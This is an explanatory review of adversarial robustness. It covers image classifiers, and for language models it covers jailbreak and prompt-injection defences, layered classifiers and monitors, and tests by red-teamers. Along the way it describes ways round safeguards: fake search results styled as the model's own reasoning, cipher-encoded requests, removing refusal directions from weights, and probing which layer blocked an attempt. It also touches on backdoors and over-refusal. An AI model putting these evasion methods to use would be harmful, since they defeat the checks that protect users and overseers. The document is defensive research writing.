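Most of the public results on adversarial training are on RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests each model with the same four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of RobustBench's hardened models with classifiers that had only ordinary training. The table gives the most robust model on three of RobustBench's tests, beside the best ordinary accuracy any classifier has achieved on the same pictures.

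| Pictures | Limit ε | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model | Best ordinary accuracy of any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 percentage points since the paper by Mądry and colleagues, even though newer models are tested against stronger attacks. An attacker can still defeat the best model on a quarter of the images, in a task with only ten classes.

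The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the figures may understate what engineers could now achieve. They also leave out a stronger result cited by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. A 2024 ImageNet model with about a billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion examples, reached 71% robust accuracy and 83.9% ordinary accuracy at the same limit.

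Differences in design explain part of the accuracy gap between hardened models and the best ordinary classifiers. Bunzel therefore also compared each hardened model with an ordinarily trained one of the same or a similar design, although about half of these matches were approximate. The hardened models were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Hardening a typical ImageNet classifier would therefore add about 85 errors per 1,000 ordinary photographs, even if nobody attacked it.

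The leaderboard also tests models mostly on the kind of change they trained against. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models and measured the attacker's changes in three ways, including by total change rather than the largest change to any one value. It reports worst-case failures that the standard test had missed.

### What more data and computation can do

Larger models and more data do help. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured by how much. They adversarially trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million computer-generated pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitted a formula to the results:

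*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of pictures, and the other letters on the right are fitted constants. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but *E* stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues translated this remaining loss into a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy.

The formula showed that the previous record-holding model was too large for the amount of data it had seen. With a better balance between model size and data, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71%, a record at the time. But they estimated that getting close to the ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Their record model had needed a little over 10²¹ operations.

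Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 altered pictures that the record model had misclassified, and judged that 727 no longer showed the labelled object. Some of these clearly showed a different one. Assuming people would correctly classify every picture the model did, they would score about 90% on the whole test, close to the predicted ceiling. Without the 727 invalid pictures, people would score 96% and the model 79%. The study was small and the judges were not independent, but it supports the view that the standard figures somewhat understate how well hardening works.

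Training on more images does not guarantee robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports a test with geometric masks in which a model trained on 5 billion images failed 39.6% of the time. The most robust of four models trained on 142 million images failed 8.1% of the time, though it was also trained by a different method.

For language models, the trend depends on whether the attacker's resources grow too. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested models that sort text, for example into spam and ordinary mail. Larger models needed fewer attack examples to become robust, but more computation. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed public results for one family of such models and found that the computation needed to push the attacker's success below 10% grows as model size to the power 0.60. A model ten times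 as large would need about four times as much (margin of error 2.6 to 6 times). The computation for the original training grows faster, so hardening takes a shrinking share of the total. But *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* also found that when attacker and defender both doubled their computation, the attacker gained at every model size tested. It suggests that still larger models might eventually reverse this.

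### Training chatbots to refuse and to resist

Zaremba and colleagues point out that adversarial training requires a list of the changes an attacker may make, and nobody can write one for text. Chatbot developers instead train against known attacks, and attackers then find others.

The basic method is refusal training. Developers collect harmful requests and train the model to prefer refusals to helpful replies. They may use a written policy to decide which replies are acceptable, but the model is trained only on the examples and has to infer the rule from them. Canale cites earlier research that this training often changes little beyond the first few words of a reply, so it may do little to stop an attack that gets the model past those words.

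Another weakness of a fixed collection of attacks is that a model can learn to resist the patterns in it and remain vulnerable to new ones. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to solve this by training an attacker as well. GPT-Red is a language model that learns to write attacks, mainly prompt injections, while a varied group of other models learns to resist them. In a typical round, a defending model's task involves reading a web page or a file.

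1. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and the material that it may alter, for example one search result. It also gets a goal, such as making the defender send out private data.
2. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender a limited number of times, and revises it.
3. Automatic checks reject attacks that a real attacker could not carry out, and these earn nothing.
4. The defender carries on with its task after reading the final version. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
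5. Training adjusts both models, and the next round begins.

Without the reward for finishing the task, a defender could do well by refusing everything. The design is close to the objective of Mądry and colleagues, with a trained model searching for the worst input. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks, so the training material doesn't run out as a fixed collection would.

OpenAI used as much computation for GPT-Red as for some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. On scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, which were not part of its training, GPT-Red succeeded in more cases than the human contestants. It also found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. One was a fake search result written in the style of the defender's reasoning, which the defender treated as its own and acted on. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, its most resistant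 model to prompt injection at that point, but Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved". The training also covers only attackers who control a single tool response or a few unprivileged files.

Canale illustrates how much hardening depends on knowing the attack. It tests five models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, each with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger in the prompt that switches on bad behaviour. When the trainer knew the trigger, training on 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor. Safety training that did not use the trigger left the backdoor working in four of the five models.

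### Reasoning before answering

Another approach is to teach the model the rule itself, in the hope that it can apply the rule to attacks it has never seen. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains how the company did this with o1, one of its first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The developers first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. They then gave it sensitive requests together with the relevant policy text, and recorded its reasoning and answers. Next they deleted the policy text from the records and trained the model on what remained, so that it learned to recall the policy without seeing it. Finally, a second model that could read the policy graded further answers.

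In one of OpenAI's examples, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods with a letter-substitution cipher. The model decodes it, detects the trick, checks the request against the policy and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests.

Results with open models are mixed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model. Both refused every harmful request that the text stated outright, but they were less reliable when they had to piece the request together from scattered fragments. They also refused far more harmless requests than the model did before safety training. These extra refusals seem avoidable. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) has the model draft an answer in its reasoning and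 check the draft before replying. It reports average scores of 99.2% for safety and 97.3% for handling harmless requests correctly, and better safety than its own open version of OpenAI's method.

A model can reason about a policy and still not act on it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier work in which many poorly aligned reasoning models recognised a harmful prompt and leaned towards refusing for most of their reasoning, but this tendency dropped sharply just before the answer.

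Developers can also let a model reason for longer, without training it against attacks. Zaremba and colleagues tested this on o1-preview and o1-mini. In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, or give the right answer plus one. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page that contained planted instructions. With more reasoning, the attacker's success rate usually fell, in many cases almost to zero. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning also tends to improve ordinary performance.

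The main exception, and the one that matters most for jailbreaks, is attacks that seek help with something harmful. In the arithmetic tests, it is obvious whether an attack has worked. But an attacker seeking harmful help could often find a wording that the policy did not clearly forbid, and more reasoning did not resolve the ambiguity.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also benefit from longer reasoning, but only while the attacker cannot access that reasoning. When the attacker can, longer reasoning consistently makes the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, so it can supplement hardening in training but is a poor replacement for it.

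### Training the internal representations

A language model represents a prompt as lists of numbers, called activations, which each layer of the network passes to the next. Some methods train these activations directly. An attacker can word a harmful request in many ways, but if the network represents all these wordings similarly, training on that representation could cover even the ones nobody has listed.

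One method, circuit breaking, pushes the model's activations for harmful content far from their original values and keeps those for harmless content in place. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes it as effective against a wide range of attacks made through the input.

Latent adversarial training applies the min-max objective inside the network. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses for comparison, the attacker may shift the activations at four points in the network by a distance of less than 6. The attacker spends 16 steps searching for the shift that makes a harmful reply most likely and a harmless one least likely. The trainer then adjusts the weights to reverse the effect, and repeats this for 500 steps. Because activations are numbers, the attack can be given a limit like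 ε, which text lacks. But it is hard to tell which real prompts a shift of 6 corresponds to, so the limit is less meaningful than it is for pictures.

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) train models on pairs of prompts. For jailbreaks, one prompt makes a harmful request plainly and the other disguises it, perhaps as a chemistry teacher's lesson plan. The training makes the model's activations for the disguised request match those for the plain one at about six positions just before the reply begins. A model that refuses the plain request should then refuse the disguised one too. For prompt injection, the pair is a document with and without a hidden instruction, and the model learns to process both as if the instruction were absent.

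Shah and colleagues tried this on five open reasoning models, using only about 100 pairs of harmful requests and 100 harmless prompts per model. Fixed jailbreaks then succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of the five. Fixed prompt injections almost never worked on three models, but they succeeded 29.6% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B in one test. The method also resisted attackers that had practised on the defended model better than training on the model's written output did, though not on every model. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by a few points. In one example, a defended model still refused to help make a drug after the researchers replaced its reasoning with that of an undefended model that had decided to help.

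### When the weights are public

All these methods put their protection in the weights, so a company that downloads a hardened model gets the protection even without installing a filter. But the weights are easy to change. Canale cites research in which further training (fine-tuning) on ten harmful examples was enough to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards, and other work in which removing about 3% of a model's parameters compromised its safety with little effect on its usefulness.

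A defence can sometimes be removed without further training. Shah and colleagues found that their jailbreak defence worked mostly by shifting the model's activations in a single direction. Subtracting that direction from a defended model made it comply again, and anyone with the weights can do the same.

Defenders have begun to treat this as a separate problem. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026) distinguishes resistance to adversarial inputs from resistance to harmful fine-tuning. It describes a defence against another threat, a tool called Heretic that edits a model to remove its refusals. Heretic must first use the model's activations to estimate where refusal is represented, and the defence trains the model so that this estimate is wrong. Another method, Representation Noising, tries to destroy the harmful information inside the model so that fine-tuning cannot recover it.

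Public weights are only a limited reason to harden a model, because anyone who can delete the filter from their copy can also fine-tune the model. Hardening helps most when the operator of the copy is honest but careless and the attacker can only send prompts. An operator who wants harmful answers may be able to undo ordinary refusal training by fine-tuning on only ten examples.

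## The case for using both

A company that serves a model from its own computers can both harden the model and put a detector around it, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the July 2025 safety report for a web-browsing assistant, gives the basic argument. Anyone who wants dangerous biological help has to get past both the model's refusals and the monitors around it, so no layer has to be perfect as long as few attacks get past all of them.

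### How much a second layer adds

Suppose a model resists 900 of 1,000 attacks, and a detector on its own would also catch 900. If their errors are independent, the detector catches 90 of the 100 attacks that fool the model, so 10 attacks (1%) succeed. If the detector misses the same 100 attacks as the model, it adds nothing, and all 100 succeed.

Real layers usually fall in between. If *r* is the correlation between the two layers' misses, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones, the share of attacks that succeed is 1% + *r* × 9%. A correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the successes, to 1.9%, and 0.5 raises them to 5.5%. The detector's value therefore depends on how often it misses attacks that have already fooled the model, which may be much more often than it misses attacks in general.

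Attackers can also try again. If 1% of attempts get past both layers, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average, compared with 10 for either layer alone. But an attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt may need only about 20. About 10 attempts would find a way past one layer, and if that part of the attack can stay the same, about 10 more would find a way past the other. Developers therefore have a reason to hide which layer blocked an attempt. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company gave outside testers this information so that they could look for weak points more systematically than ordinary users can.

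Failed attacks help the defender because a detector can record them. To test this for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI sent two days of its testers' conversations to the staff who enforce its usage rules, who banned every active tester's account. Bans do less to stop someone who can keep opening new accounts.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on combining the two defences. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that adds two detectors, one for prompts and one for replies, to a model trained to refuse harmful requests. The detectors' training starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. For example, the detectors should allow a recipe for mustard but block one for mustard gas.

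Anthropic's model, Claude, then writes many prompts and replies of every kind on the list. Anthropic translates some, rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the whole collection. It adds harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false alarms. If attackers find a gap, engineers can change the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

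Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in place. The classifiers therefore missed about 5% (4.4/86) of the attacks that worked on the model alone.

The model's own training stopped only 14% of the attacks, so nearly all the protection came from the detectors. This comparison disadvantages the model because Anthropic deliberately included many of the attacks that work best on current models. It also included attacks designed to evade classifiers, but a fixed set of prompts can't adapt to a defence as a person would.

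The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 of the 5,000 sampled), which was not statistically significant.

Anthropic also ran a bounty programme for an earlier prototype. In it, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

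For a week in February 2025, members of the public tried to get the improved version to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. No one got answers to all eight in the first five days. In the last two days, four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

The public test was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the answer in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have fixed them as attacks came in.

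### A stronger and cheaper version

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the system in three steps. They first replaced the two detectors with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. This helps because a reply that looks innocent by itself can be plainly harmful as an answer to a particular request. The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of serious failures in tests by paid attackers, but it cost 50% more to run than the two detectors.

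To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. The small one checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. Suppose the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the small one uses a third of a unit. If the small one passes on 10% of exchanges, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per exchange. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so further reductions had to come mainly from the first stage.

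The last step was to use a linear probe, so the first stage needed almost no extra computation. The probe reuses the activations that the guarded model already computes as it writes. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

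Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to score a reply before it is finished. If two replies begin with the same harmless sentences and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues made errors count most where the probe's harm score was highest, so the probe could score the opening as harmless with little penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not set off an alarm.

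In the final system, the probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange too, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7. The classifier's score can therefore outweigh a moderately suspicious score from the probe.

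Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges for a closer check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have turned away about 110 times as many. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the extra computation at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

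The table compares the four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that worked on more than five of eight forbidden questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Costs are relative to the first row.

| System | Cost | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
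| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The first row is a re-creation of the 2025 design, which is why its refusal rate is 0.073% rather than 0.38%. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, measured against the older 0.38% figure. Compared with the re-creation, the drop is about a third. The new system refuses slightly more often than the two-stage cascade did.

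Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours. None found a strategy that worked on all eight questions. The cost saving is certain, but the evidence for better security rests on very few failures. If the final system were only as secure as the one in the first row, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. That calculation treats all attempts as equally good, and the questions and prizes changed between rounds.

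### Whether the layers miss the same attacks

A probe uses the guarded model's activations, while a separate classifier has only the text. Cunningham and colleagues tested whether this difference makes the two detectors' errors more independent. They used each detector's suspicion score to rank about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work they had not used in training. The probe's ranking agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' rankings agreed with each other, even though all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data.

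Averaging the scores of the probe and the small classifier stopped many more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two separate classifiers helped only modestly. This is good evidence that the probe and the small classifier make partly independent errors, but it has limits. Agreement across a whole ranking is an indirect measure of how often two detectors miss the same attack. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the mix of scores that did best on the test data, although an equal mix was nearly as good for the probe and the small classifier. The most important limit is that the attacks were old and none had been written to fool this probe. Anthropic argues that attackers will find a model's activations harder to manipulate than its answers, but only tests against the running system can show whether this is true.

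A cascade also gives up some of the benefit of having two detectors. It refuses an exchange only if the first stage flags it and the second confirms the suspicion, so an attack needs to fool only one stage. If the first stage misses 2% of attacks and the second misses 5%, and their errors are independent, 6.9% get through. A system that refused an exchange whenever either stage flagged it would let through 0.1%, but with many more false alarms. To succeed, an attack must still get past the model as well as the cascade.

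Developers compensate by making the first stage very sensitive. For the two-stage cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests. They could do this because a false alarm at that stage only requires some extra computation. The probe, for instance, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which would have been a serious fault if it had made the final decision.

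Even a well-designed cascade can fail against better attackers. No bounty participant found a strategy that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions in nearly full detail. But experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. So when a bounty finds no universal jailbreak, one may still exist.

Layers can also fail together for ordinary engineering reasons. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. Their calculation of missed-attack rates doesn't account for cases where the text never reaches a classifier.

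Another benefit of layered defenses is that getting past them can make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 take a graduate-level science test under two attacks of the kind that had worked on the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. The gap between the two worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

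### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI's monitor for biological risks in ChatGPT agent is also a cascade. A fast classifier checks whether a message, tool call or reply is related to biology. If it is, a reasoning model determines which part of a written list of biological threats it falls under, if any, and whether the user may see it.

For each tier, OpenAI reports recall, the share of relevant content that the tier flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

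| Tier | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier, on examples like real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on deliberately hard examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If these figures held for the same attacks and the tiers made independent errors, the monitor would catch 96.0% × 83.8%, or about 80%, of dangerous content. The model behaved safely on 87.9% of difficult prompts written by testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety. If its errors were also independent of the monitor's, about 2.4% of such prompts would get through both. The real figure could be quite different, because each test used its own examples, and OpenAI had filled the reasoning monitor's test with borderline cases and attacks that an earlier version had missed.

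Outside tests gave some support for using several layers of defence. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the system and found three weaknesses that defeated some of the layers but not all. It also warned that the system's heavy reliance on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use could create a single point of failure. Over four rounds of testing, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. Unlike ordinary attackers, its testers could read OpenAI's internal policies and the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI patched all seven vulnerabilities.

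OpenAI used the same list of biological threats to train the model and to build the monitor, so both may miss a danger that the list leaves out. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, OpenAI was training the model's biological refusals separately from the classifiers, in its words "to decorrelate our safeguards". Separate training should reduce shared mistakes, although a gap in the policy could still affect both.

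Astra's monitor also has more ways to detect an attack. Several topic classifiers check each conversation, some using the model's activations, and a flag from any one triggers the reasoning monitor. For higher-risk uses, another set of activation classifiers checks for signs that the model is about to produce harmful output. The system then pauses the reply until a separate check clears or blocks it.

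The model itself has become much harder to fool. With no monitors running, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of jailbreak prompts about severe biological risks, and Astra refused 98.2%. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a rise from 59% to 91.5%. The prompts came from automated attackers that had been told to break earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Still, half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

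A model this resistant leaves fewer attacks for the detector to catch than in Anthropic's 2025 test, where the model stopped only 14% of them. OpenAI still needed the detector. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, but OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with hacking, and it added further protections. The combined system also still misjudges some requests. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

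### How long an expert needs

AISI measures safeguards by the time its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts defeated the earlier one in 10 minutes with a method already public. They needed more than 7 hours and a new method to defeat the later one. Both tests concerned biological misuse, and AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer.

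AISI attributes the progress to added layers of defence, including training models to reason about safety policies, monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster repair of known weaknesses. The comparison doesn't show how much each layer contributed. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and only some companies improved, in some subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, by Davies (2025), who leads AISI's team of attackers, puts the time needed to find a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were hardly more resistant, which suggests that resistance depends on how much work a developer puts into its defences.

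Strong protection has since spread beyond biology, but it can still be broken. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for their newest system. The next month, AISI announced an automated way to produce such jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

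Seven hours is little protection against a determined expert. It protects more against someone with less skill, or someone whose account the company closes after the first few dozen suspicious prompts. Automation weakens both protections because it reduces the skill and patience an attack requires.

### Both defences in one network

Image researchers have also tried to build both defences into a single classifier. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give every altered picture its original label. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2020), David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele instead trained the network to become less confident as the alteration grows. The system abstains when confidence falls below a threshold.

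For a picture with *K* possible labels, the training target for the correct label is λ + (1 − λ)/*K*, where λ = (1 − *s*/ε)^ρ. Here *s* is the size of the change to the picture, ε is the largest change used in training, and ρ controls how quickly confidence should fall as the change grows. With ten labels and ρ set to 10, the target is 100% for an unaltered picture, 41% for a change one tenth the size of ε, and just above the 10% of a random guess for a change half the size of ε.

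Stutz and colleagues reasoned that a network's low confidence generalises to new attacks more easily than its correct answers do. Although they trained their classifier only on small changes to each colour value, it also became more resistant to larger changes and to changes measured in other ways. It was more accurate on unaltered pictures than an ordinary adversarially trained network. To test it fairly, they designed attacks to find high-confidence wrong answers.

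However, such a system may abstain on slightly altered pictures that a robust classifier would label correctly. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023), Jiefeng Chen and colleagues argued that the penalty for abstaining should be highest when the change is tiny and fall as the change grows, because a system that stopped working whenever a few pixels shifted would be unacceptable.

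One method starts with an adversarially trained network. For each image, it searches for a very small further change that would alter the label, and abstains if it finds one. On CIFAR-10, under attacks designed for the defence, this reduced the total loss from errors and abstentions by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods. However, the answer and the decision to abstain still come from the same network, so their errors are likely to coincide more than those of two separate layers of defence. If an attacker finds an image whose wrong label stays the same under very small changes, the system gives the wrong answer without abstaining.

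## Whether detecting an attack is easier than resisting it

Tramèr proved that, for small changes to pictures, detecting an attack is not much easier than resisting it. Anyone who has a detector that withstands changes of size ε can build from it a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2, although the classifier may be far too slow to use. Many researchers who struggled to harden classifiers had turned to detectors instead, because noticing that someone has tampered with a picture seems easier than saying correctly what the picture shows.

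Tramèr compares two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. One is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 4/255. The other can also reject inputs, and reaches 90% at 8/255. The two claims are equivalent if computing time is ignored. In 2022, however, researchers would have doubted the first, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. They would have found the second more believable, because detection had a reputation for being easier and there was no settled record to compare it with.

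### From a detector to a classifier

As before, a detector is safe on a picture *x* if it labels *x* correctly and gives no wrong label to any picture within ε of *x*. The new classifier takes a picture *x̂*, which an attacker may have altered, and does the following.

1. It runs the detector on *x̂*. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns that label.
2. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches all the pictures within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that picture.
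3. If there is no such picture, it guesses.

Suppose that the detector is safe on *x* and that the attacker has moved *x* to *x̂*, a distance of at most ε/2. If the detector accepts *x̂*, its label is right, because *x̂* is within ε of *x*. If it rejects *x̂*, the search cannot come back empty, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other picture, *x′*, first. But a direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third (the triangle inequality), so

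*d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x̂*) + *d*(*x̂*, *x′*) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

The picture *x′* is therefore within ε of *x*, where the detector gives only correct labels. So the classifier withstands changes of up to ε/2 on every picture where the detector is safe at ε. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered pictures, because it repeats every label the detector gives.

An example with a single colour value shows why the distance halves. Suppose the value is 120 and ε is 8, so the detector gives no wrong label between 112 and 128. If the attacker moves the value to 124, the classifier searches from 120 to 128, which includes the original and stays inside the safe range. If the attacker could move it to 126, the classifier would search from 122 to 130, missing the original and possibly picking up a wrong label at 129 or 130.

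The same argument applies to error-correcting codes, which protect messages against noise. Suppose a sender writes 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped digits, because turning one valid word into the other takes three flips. But only one flip can be corrected, by choosing the nearer valid word, so that 001 becomes 000. In general, a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many. In Tramèr's version, the unaltered picture is the valid word and the attacker's changes are the noise.

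### From a classifier to a detector

The theorem also has a converse. A classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 can be turned into a detector, which runs the classifier on *x̂* and then searches within ε/2 of *x̂* for a picture with a different label. If the detector finds one, it rejects *x̂*. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

To fool this detector, an attacker who starts from *x* needs an *x̂* within ε of *x* such that the classifier gives the same wrong label to *x̂* and everything within ε/2 of it. The image halfway between *x* and *x̂* would then get that wrong label too. But that image is within ε/2 of *x*, where the classifier is always right, so no such *x̂* exists.

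This detector is less accurate on unaltered pictures than the classifier it is built from. It accepts a picture only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within ε/2 of it, so its accuracy on unaltered pictures equals the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench labels 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.28% under every attack in the test at 8/255. If 75.28% is the model's true robust accuracy, a detector built from it would be safe on 75.28% of pictures at 16/255. Out of every 100 unaltered pictures, it would also reject about 18 that the classifier gets right.

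### Checking published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For one of them, Miller and colleagues had reported results on CIFAR-10 that amount to 75% robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 2.9. This distance is enough to change each of a picture's 3,072 colour values by about 13 of 255 steps. If the result were right, there would be a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best classifier known at the time reached 30%.

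Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known, but none of the papers mentioned this. The table shows six of the 14 comparisons, including the two exceptions. Limits given as fractions of 255 apply to each colour value, and the other limits are Euclidean distances.

| Pictures | Detector's limit | Robust accuracy implied by its results | Best classifier at half that limit |
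|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Where a paper gave only error rates, Tramèr subtracted them all from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector had 20% false positives, 19% false negatives and 5% ordinary errors, which leaves a claimed accuracy of at least 56%. This method tends to understate the claim, because the same picture can count towards more than one kind of error. But most of the papers had tested only a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as claims about every attack within the limit. The theorem shows that a result is too good to accept without a much harder test, though it can't show that the detector fails. Attackers later broke several of these detectors by adapting to them.

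Some claims were implausible even without the theorem. One detector for handwritten digits allowed changes of up to 8.9, more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit. Classifiers have improved since 2022, but the 81% in the table would still imply a record, because no model on RobustBench exceeds 75.28% even at the smaller limit of 8/255.

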